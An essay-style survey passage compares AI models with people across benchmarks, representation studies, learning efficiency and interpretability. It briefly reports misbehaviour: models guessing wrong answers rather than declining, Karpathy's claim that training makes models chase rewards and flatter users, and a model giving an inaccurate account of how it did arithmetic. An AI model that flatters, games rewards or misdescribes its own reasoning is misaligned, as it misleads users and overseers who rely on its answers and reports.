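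ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust special set-ups. In its April tests, software that one research team had built around Opus 4.6 raised the model's score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1 per cent, but left it at zero on another game. The software contained a strategy that suited only some games. ARC Prize decided to keep such scores off its official leaderboard. But OpenAI's context management is a general feature, and Astra scored its 99.9 per cent on games held back from the public. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

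The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher score is more appropriate for comparing a machine with people, because a person playing the game also remembers what she was thinking a move ago. The result is still open to some doubt, because a developer who can't train a model on the hidden games can still train it on thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* says this probably happened with the two earlier tests in the series, and ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't address whether it happened again.

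ARC Prize had expected economy of action to keep distinguishing people from machines, but it now says that this no longer distinguishes people from Astra. It does not say that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks, and ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### Guessing

Another apparent weakness of language models is that they often invent an answer when they don't know one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, defines the "hallucination rate" as

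wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 18, its rate is 12/30, or 40 per cent. The rate excludes the questions the model got right, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer.

The leading models differ widely in their guessing rates, meaning how often they give a wrong answer when they fail to give the right one. In autumn 2026 two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had rates of 4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, 79 per cent, and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it got about 12 per cent wrong. Its guessing rate was therefore 12 out of 21, or more than half. Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51 per cent in September, down from 92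 per cent for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In April the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed for any model was 17 per cent, although the questions have changed somewhat since.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The third-lowest in the autumn, 8 per cent, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model that declined every question would score zero. A high rate doesn't prove that a model can't tell what it knows, because training may simply reward confident claims, as AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer loses a point, the expected gain is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half. Developers can therefore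 change how often a model guesses by changing the penalty, without making it any better at judging its own knowledge. The gap between Gemini and Claude may reflect such choices as much as ability. These figures also compare models only with one another, so they don't show how any model compares with people.

### Whether the gaps close or move

Some researchers think the remaining weaknesses will disappear one after another. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine the domains where GPT-5 lost points and ask what would fix each one. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. On visual IQ puzzles, top models did 15 to 40 points better when the puzzles were described in words, which suggests that they had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary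 engineering to close nearly all the gaps. The exception is long-term memory, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who helped write the AGI definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

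The essay *Continual Learning* argues that forecasters can't extrapolate progress in a domain where performance is stuck at zero, because there is no trend to extend. This is a fair objection to predicting dates, but ARC-AGI-3 weakens it as a reason to expect slow progress. Scores on that benchmark had also been close to zero, with no visible trend, until one model nearly reached the maximum about six months after the launch.

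Others, including Mitchell, doubt that closing the measured gaps means closing all of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in the same month as its success on ARC-AGI-3, Astra got the top score on a test of reasoning over long professional documents, but that score was only 33.2 per cent. In October it passed 28.7 per cent of the tasks in *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how agents handle conflicts with other agents when using computers. It also scored 48.3 per cent on the engineering problems of *PLE* (2026) that month.

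Such numbers can make the gaps look larger than they are. The document test gives credit for a task only if the answer meets all the criteria, and its 100 documents have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. A model that met each criterion independently 92 per cent of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks, because 0.92¹³ is about 0.34. The score of 33 per cent also compares the model with a perfect score, and people might do worse. New tests will nearly always show low scores, since designers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass.

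The evidence supports one of Khoja and Hiscott's points, that a seemingly basic weakness can disappear within months. It doesn't show that the unmeasured half of DeepMind's profile is improving as quickly. Even if machines closed every gap, their profile would still differ from a human one because they are already far better than people at some tasks.

To find out whether the gaps are closing generally, researchers would need tests that weren't chosen for being hard for machines. Psychologists could take the five faculties that lacked good tests, choose tasks for how well they measure those faculties in people, and collect results from a representative group of adults. They would then run the strongest models, before developers could train for the tasks. If abilities are improving across the board, the models should start near or above the human median, and fall below it on fewer faculties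 with each new set of tests. If developers are mainly fixing the weaknesses that tests expose, the models should start well below the median on each new set and catch up only after it is published. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 fits the second pattern, since models that had done well on the earlier tests in the series began below 1 per cent. But its designers were looking for what machines still lacked, and no model as strong as Astra had yet tried it.

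## Whether machines give human answers and represent the world as people do

Tests of ability mark answers as right or wrong, but many everyday questions have no right answer. Suppose a cook leaves a pan on the stove to answer the phone, a guest notices the smoke and says nothing, and the dinner burns. Most people have a view about how to divide the blame. A machine could match people on every ability test and yet blame the guest far more than they do. It could also divide the blame as people do but represent cooks, guests and dinners in a way that bears little resemblance to how a brain represents them.

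### The argument for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way as one another, and they suggest that brains may represent it similarly. With a further premise about training data, their reasoning becomes a general case for expecting machines to resemble people:

1. There is one world, and pictures, sentences and sounds are all records of it.
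2. The more tasks a learner has to do well, the fewer ways of representing the world will serve for all of them.
3. Large networks are more likely than small ones to find a representation that works, and they favour simple ones.
4. Human brains face the same problem of extracting structure from what they see and hear.
5. Models learn largely from things that people wrote, photographed or drew.

If all this is true, better machines should represent the world more as people do, and give more human answers.

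The argument relies heavily on its premise about tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night in photographs can use average brightness. If it also has to name animals and judge distances, it needs more than brightness, and the representations that suit all three tasks have more in common. Huh and colleagues accept that this reasoning covers only systems built for many tasks. A program that only predicts protein shapes may rely on shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. They also point out that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, so some of the convergence may come from designers' choices even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

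The argument's two reasons for expecting resemblance lead to different predictions about mistakes. If machines resemble people because both learn about the same world, machines should share our knowledge but not our errors, whereas if the resemblance comes from learning from human records, they should pick up our errors too.

### Human answers in 258 experiments

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 language models the same experiments that psychologists had given to people. The 258 experiments, drawn from 100 papers, mostly test common sense, such as working out what someone wants, assigning blame or judging how objects will behave. The models received closely matched instructions and answered each item ten times.

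The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between people's average answers and the model's. Suppose people rate how much each of four cooks is to blame for a burnt dinner, from 0 to 100, and their averages are 20, 40, 60 and 80. A model gives 20, 60, 40 and 80, so it has the two middle cases the wrong way round. Writing h for the human averages, m for the model's, and h̄ and m̄ for their means (both 50 here),

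R² = [Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄)]² / [Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²] = 1,600² / (2,000 × 2,000) = 0.64.

A perfect match gives a correlation of 1, but so would answers of 10, 20, 30 and 40 from a model, because correlation ignores the overall level. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the full spread of people's answers and the model's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For this measure, they asked the model to state a spread of answers, because its repeated answers hardly varied.

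To measure how well one group of people predicts another, the researchers randomly split the participants in half, compared the halves, and corrected for the smaller group size.

| Material | Best model's R² | People's R² | Best model's distance | People's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

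On text and images, the best models did slightly worse than the imaginary one that swapped two of the four cooks. A fresh group of people is probably a fairer standard than two halves of the same group. Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new participants for 15 of the experiments, and their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 on the same 15. The gap is smaller on this comparison but still large, and noisy data and badly copied experiments can't fully explain it.

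Larger models gave more human answers. Among models with published weights, the correlation between size and fit was 0.81 for text, about 0.75 for images and 0.81 for video. Newer models also tend to be larger, so Wu and colleagues estimated the effects of size and release date together. Size still mattered for every kind of material, as the premise about large networks predicts, while a later release date made a detectable difference only for video. But the gains were much slower than on tests of mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that training is the reason, because developers can automatically check a proof but not whether an answer about blame is the one people would give. The explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so the study doesn't cover any released since.

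The fit was weakest in physical reasoning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. These experiments often show complex scenes in continuous motion, while many others use still pictures or simple grids. A model might therefore reason about falling blocks much as people do but fail because it can't see clearly which block is moving. Fit also varied widely among experiments on the same topic, sometimes within one paper, so "physical reasoning" may be too broad a category to explain much.

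Wu and colleagues tested whether the models differ from people only because they are better, using the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People got 79 per cent right on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's answers tended to resemble people's more in the experiments where it did better relative to them, with a correlation of 0.72 (plausible range 0.19 to 0.93). If superhuman ability explained why its answers differed from people's, the correlation should have been negative. Eleven experiments are too few to settle the matter, but most of the others involve judgements, such as how much blame someone deserves, where it is hard to say what a superhuman answer would be.

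The models might also have seen the experiments in training. When Wu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the materials, it named the exact title of the original paper in 29 of 175 cases. The fit was not noticeably better for the papers it recognised.

### Whether machines make human mistakes

Mistakes can reveal more than right answers, since there is usually one way to be right and many ways to be wrong. Take the pupil and the machine who each miss 20 of 100 exam questions, four of them in common if their mistakes are independent. They would then both be right on 64, so they would have the same result on 68. Suppose they share 12 mistakes instead. Then they are both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, which makes 84. Error consistency measures how far this exceeds chance:

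κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the two go wrong on exactly the same questions. Correcting for chance is essential when observers are accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time. They would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5 per cent of items even if their errors were unrelated.

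On the image-recognition test *LAION-C* (2025), the error consistency between people and vision models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The test's designers consider this a large difference, but people don't make identical mistakes either. In a test with silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* found an average of 0.489 between pairs of people, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812. The two tests used different pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a value near 0.5 is a more realistic standard than 1, and the most humanlike vision models may not be far below it.

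Language models share some human errors in reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and 46 models pairs of everyday problems that differed only in context or framing, and found that people and models were inconsistent across the pairs in similar ways. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers to grid puzzles into seven kinds of cognitive error and found a similar mix in people and models, although the effects of order were weaker and less consistent in the models. These results favour the premise about human records, since there would be no reason for a machine that learned only from the world to make mistakes over the same wording as people do.

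In other tests, people and models have trouble with different things. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematics and algorithms, with 76 per cent right, and best on vision, with 84 per cent. Eighteen models showed the reverse order, from 98 per cent in mathematics to 83 per cent in vision. People and models answered different questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. People most often failed at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People also found it easy to count objects in a picture, which was among the models' weakest skills.

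### Whether machines make each other's mistakes

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) offers the most direct comparison, testing how well people and four AI models detect synthetic images in legal evidence. Across 999 images, any two models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, so the models tended to be right and wrong on the same images. People's results correlated with each model's at only 0.26 to 0.34. Part of this gap may come from lapses of attention, because random slips lower a person's correlation with both the models and other people. It would take a lot of slips to explain a gap of this size, but the comparison would be much stronger if we knew how well people's results correlate with each other.

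Larger studies compare models only with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected from random picks among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on that subject and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

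Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people who know nothing of each other will also choose the same wrong option if it looks much more tempting than the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a somewhat stricter baseline that accounts for each model's habit of favouring certain option positions, such as the first in the list. On hard science questions that both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they gave the same answer 71 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent expected from those habits. This result rests on just 14 questions, and tempting wrong options could still explain it. To rule that out, researchers would have to give people the same questions and see whether they choose the same wrong answers as often.

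*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models from different companies on their probability estimates for 568 events. Their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier work. This measure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because the same outcome enters each model's error. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters' guesses scattered independently around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, without any shared belief about the events. Unless the earlier work measured errors in the same way, the human figure isn't a fair comparison.

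Spiro also compared the topics on which human and model forecasts ran too high. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns correlated at 0.87 across five topics, which he takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This fits the results on everyday reasoning, but five topics are very few, and the correlation was −0.28 on questions that closed after the launch.

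Models probably share more errors with each other than with people. This matters for anyone who checks a machine's work, such as an accountant reviewing a client's tax return.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers compare representations as well as answers, by checking which items each network represents similarly. They can't compare the numbers directly, because one network may use 768 numbers for each item and another 4,096, and the tenth number in one has no special connection to the tenth in the other.

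Huh and colleagues compare models by counting the nearest neighbours they share. Suppose an image model receives photographs of a cat, a dog, a wolf, a car and a van, and a text model receives their captions. For each item, we find the closest other item in each model and count how often the two match.

| Item | Closest in the image model | Closest in the text model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |
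| Dog | Wolf | Cat | No |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Car | Van | Van | Yes |
| Van | Car | Car | Yes |

The models differ only on the dog, which looks like a wolf but often appears in writing alongside cats. They agree on four items out of five, so the score is 0.8. With k neighbours for each item instead of one, the score is the average of

(number of shared neighbours) / k.

If the two models were unrelated, the expected score would be k / (n − 1) for n items, which is 1/4 here.

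Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare 78 vision models and found that the models that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. They concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows in the allegory.

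They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world where every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. The similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If a and b each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.01, giving a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0. Since every picture has exactly one matching sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, and both networks learn the same similarities. In a real example, networks that learn which colour words occur together in text arrange colours roughly as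 human vision does.

Outside the idealised world, pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph is equivalent to "I believe in the freedom of speech". The highest match they found between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. Chance would give about 0.01 with 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so the models certainly share something, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement.

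### Two corrections in 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. Many studies use measures that compare the overall layout of two representations, including how far apart distant items are. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose each network assigns d random numbers to each of n items. Across the items, each of the first network's d numbers will correlate slightly by chance with each of the second's. These d² small correlations add up, so the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Wider networks, which have a larger d, therefore score as more similar even if their representations are unrelated.

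Depth has a similar effect. Researchers don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that means 900 comparisons. If each comparison independently had a 1 per cent chance of a high score by luck, at least one high score would be almost certain. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but a high score by luck is still more likely with deeper networks.

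To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each photograph is paired with a random one, search for the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. They take a threshold, τ, that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score, s, is above the threshold, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and otherwise it is zero. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

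Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The problem affects neighbour counts much less because their chance level depends on k and n, not on a network's width. They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them. In the example with five items, both models might put the car next to the van while one places vehicles close to animals and the other places them far away.

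Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1 per cent, and in such a small collection the nearest thing to a car may be any other vehicle. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, the vision model's nearest match for a car may be one photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When they counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models held steady at every collection size.

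Stronger models also don't seem to be closing the gap. In a set of 55 language models, the more recent ones did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge but didn't match the vision models any more closely, although the 2024 trend suggested they would. Longer captions improved the match up to about 100 to 250 words, then made little difference. If details missing from the captions were the only cause of the gap, it should have kept shrinking as the captions got longer.

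I expect both corrections to hold, because each explains the other's results. Vision and language models both group cats with dogs and cars with vans, but they differ on finer distinctions.

 

Two networks can also match well on neighbours while responding to different things. Both may group pictures of camels together, one because of the animals' shape and the other because of the sand behind them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore argues that measures of similarity can't establish what a representation is about, and suggests looking at how a system uses it in tasks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It used a simple mapping to connect parts of different networks that predict how a scene will change. Several pairs of good models could still plan successfully when connected this way, although the networks' architecture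 limited how far this worked.

### What brain recordings add

Comparisons between networks show whether machines resemble each other. To compare them with people, researchers use brain recordings. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In most of them, people read, listened or watched in a scanner, and the researchers gave the same material to a model. They then looked for the weights w₁ to w_d that best predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's numbers x₁ to x_d:

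predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d.

The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the model's brain score.

Several of the studies found higher brain scores for larger models, as the convergence argument predicts, but a larger model also has more numbers for the formula to draw on. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, scored almost as high as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole supports convergence, but the Lin and Hosseini results suggest a more limited conclusion, that models pick up some brainlike structure early and may gain little more from further training.

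The evidence from vision is stronger. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced every vision model's representation to 300 numbers before fitting it to brain scans, so that larger models had no advantage from having larger representations. The models that recognised images best also matched the brain and each other best. In some higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60 per cent of the maximum score possible given the noise in the scans.

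In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, from six people watching a television comedy. They studied 14 models trained on EEG recordings and found that the models that captured more features of the recordings were more alike. Their match with vision and language models was mixed. Part of this match may arise because brain activity and television scenes both change gradually, so each moment resembles the one before. To allow for this, the researchers shifted one recording in time against the other and counted only the similarity above what remained after the shift. When they measured similarity by shared neighbours, the excess was modest.

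A brain score shows that a model contains information that is also present in the brain. Many procedures are compatible with that, so even an excellent score would not show that the model and the brain work in the same way. On a sunny day, a simple formula can predict the reading of a wristwatch from the angle of a sundial's shadow, although the watch has a quartz crystal and the sundial has no moving parts. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to study such systems: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The sundial and the watch solve the same problem with different procedures and different parts.

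A better way to compare procedures is to change a task and see whether people and machines make mistakes at the same point. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still gave that answer. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared if the text stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. The model could apparently keep track of beliefs but failed to work out what the person could see, a step that people take without noticing.

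## Whether machines learn and want as people do

A language model can work out what someone believes about a bag of popcorn, but it learned to do so from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it has no desire to eat. These differences in learning and motives may not show up in a test, but they can affect what a system does in situations that no test covered.

### The argument for divergence

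Most of the case for expecting machines to stay unlike people comes from Karpathy's *The space of minds*. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Models run on chips, while human minds run on brain tissue.
2. Models learn by a different rule. An algorithm adjusts their weights, and nobody knows what rule the brain follows.
3. Models exist in a different way. A person has one body and never stops learning, whereas a model starts each task from fixed weights, and many copies can run at once.
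4. Different pressures shape them: survival and reproduction for animals, and text prediction, set tasks and users' approval for models.
5. In the long run, this pressure matters more than anything else to what a system becomes.

An animal can die if it fails at any one task, so evolution favoured all-round competence. A model faces no such penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so its abilities can stay uneven. Karpathy also thinks each pressure produces its own drives. Natural selection gave animals fear, anger and a desire for status. Training on set tasks gives models an urge to guess what will earn the reward, and selection by users' approval makes them flatter people.

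The premise about chips adds the least to Karpathy's argument. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that any computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and they count the brain as a computer. If they are right, chips may make some kinds of mind slow or expensive to build but don't rule any out. People who think minds depend on living tissue will disagree, but his argument doesn't rely on that claim.

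Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, both Google executives, expect the distinction between training a model and running it to disappear, as new chips let systems adjust their own parameters while they work. This would make models more like people, who also keep learning as they work. But in his November 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel points out that copies of a model could learn different jobs and then merge what they had learned, which people can't do.

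### The words a child hears

Nobody knows the brain's learning rule, so researchers compare learning efficiency, or how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and 30 to 40 million at most by age three. Developers routinely train models on trillions of words, and a person hearing ten million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion.

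That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so grammar alone is a fairer test. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, say that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested a small model that had read about 230 billion words, over 2,000 times as many. The model scored only about 80 per cent on a grammar test where guessing would score about 50 per cent. Even this comparison is rough, because a child also sees and touches what people are talking about, and can answer back.

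*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between six months and three years of age. The models improved acceptably on grammar as the amount of speech grew, but they improved more slowly on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text did. This makes sense if children learn what words mean largely from things a transcript leaves out.

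Children also get better at learning as they grow. Frank analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say. In his model, the odds that a child of age t says a given word are proportional to

t^κ.

If every month of speech counted equally, κ would be 1, but Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A child who has a 20 per cent chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months would have a chance of just under 22 per cent at 22 months if κ were 1, and about 41 per cent if it were 10.6.

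Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ was about 1. He suggests that older children learn faster because their memory and processing speed have matured, and because they use the words they know to work out new ones. Some of the children's acceleration may come from growing skill at speaking, since parents reported the words their children said, not the ones they understood. The models were also far smaller than the ones people now use.

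The efficiency gap partly reflects current methods. In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants train models on a limited number of words, up to 100 million in the larger of the two standard contests. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) notes that the most promising gains in past years came from changing the network's design and what it was trained to do.

### Learning within a task

Large models can also learn from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2022 test in which Lakretz and colleagues gave several language models sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" has to agree with "man". The models were almost perfect when the verb came straight after "man", but did worse than chance when three words came between them.

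Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that people in these experiments received instructions and the models did not. When he put two example sentences in the prompt, a small version of the model Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and a larger version beat them on almost all the constructions. Chinchilla was also bigger than the earlier models, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement. More recently, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median player.

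Frank replies that this kind of quick learning usually appears only after a model has trained on vastly more data than any child receives. That is a serious drawback, but it may not be a fair measure of the learning method, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network starts with random weights. Sutskever sees pretraining as an attempt to do the work of both evolution and childhood, though he thinks it differs greatly from each. If so, part of the model's training data replaces what a child inherits, and comparing word counts can't show how much of the gap comes from inefficient learning.

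### Sutskever's claim about generalisation

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first.

Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing training tasks that resemble the tests the public will use to judge their models.

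Evolution might explain why people need less practice. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but he says mathematics and programming are too recent. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. This doesn't necessarily follow, because people may do mathematics with older abilities, such as a sense of space, that evolution had time to shape.

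Results from 2026 weaken part of his claim. Astra's success in games it hadn't seen, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November, are hard to explain if models can only repeat well-practised techniques. But neither result shows how much practice the models needed, and models can get plenty of practice in mathematics because their work can be checked automatically. Frank's findings support Sutskever on efficiency, at least for small models. Lappin, writing before Astra's release, also reports that models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another drops quickly on material unlike their training data.

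Patel raised another difference that these results don't address. A senior researcher can teach a junior one by showing how she works, without scoring each attempt, but developers usually have to build scored tasks to train models.

### A human answer by an unfamiliar route

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers traced which internal features, or patterns of activity, influenced the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

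When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, rather than the less humanlike method it had used. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing it.

The model's way of adding isn't wholly foreign to people, who also estimate sums and know by heart that 6 + 9 = 15. In other tasks, the same model worked much as a person might. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then found Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". Even on short prompts, their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so these cases can't show how often its procedures resemble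 ours.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in the program that people might not have. They searched its internal representations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and examples of it helped a weaker version of the program improve.

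Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. All four improved, one of them from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

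In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then withdrew it to the same square. The advance weakened the enemy king's position, so White could later give up the queen and still stand better. A grandmaster called another plan based on the same idea "not natural".

Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. No comparison group took both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier, or the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Still, the results suggest that experts can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar ideas by studying examples, even when nobody can put the ideas into words.

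AlphaZero also offers some of the best evidence against Karpathy's premise about pressure. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's network, although its training never rewarded it for playing or representing the game as people do. The rules of chess alone seem to have led both people and the program to those concepts.

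### Resemblance as a design choice

Pretraining on human text moves a language model towards human habits, but later reinforcement learning on checkable results can lead it away from them, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows.

DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward r. The algorithm then calculated

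A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and made answers with a positive A more likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Apart from a reward for marking where the reasoning began and ended, R1-Zero's score didn't depend on how it reached the answer.

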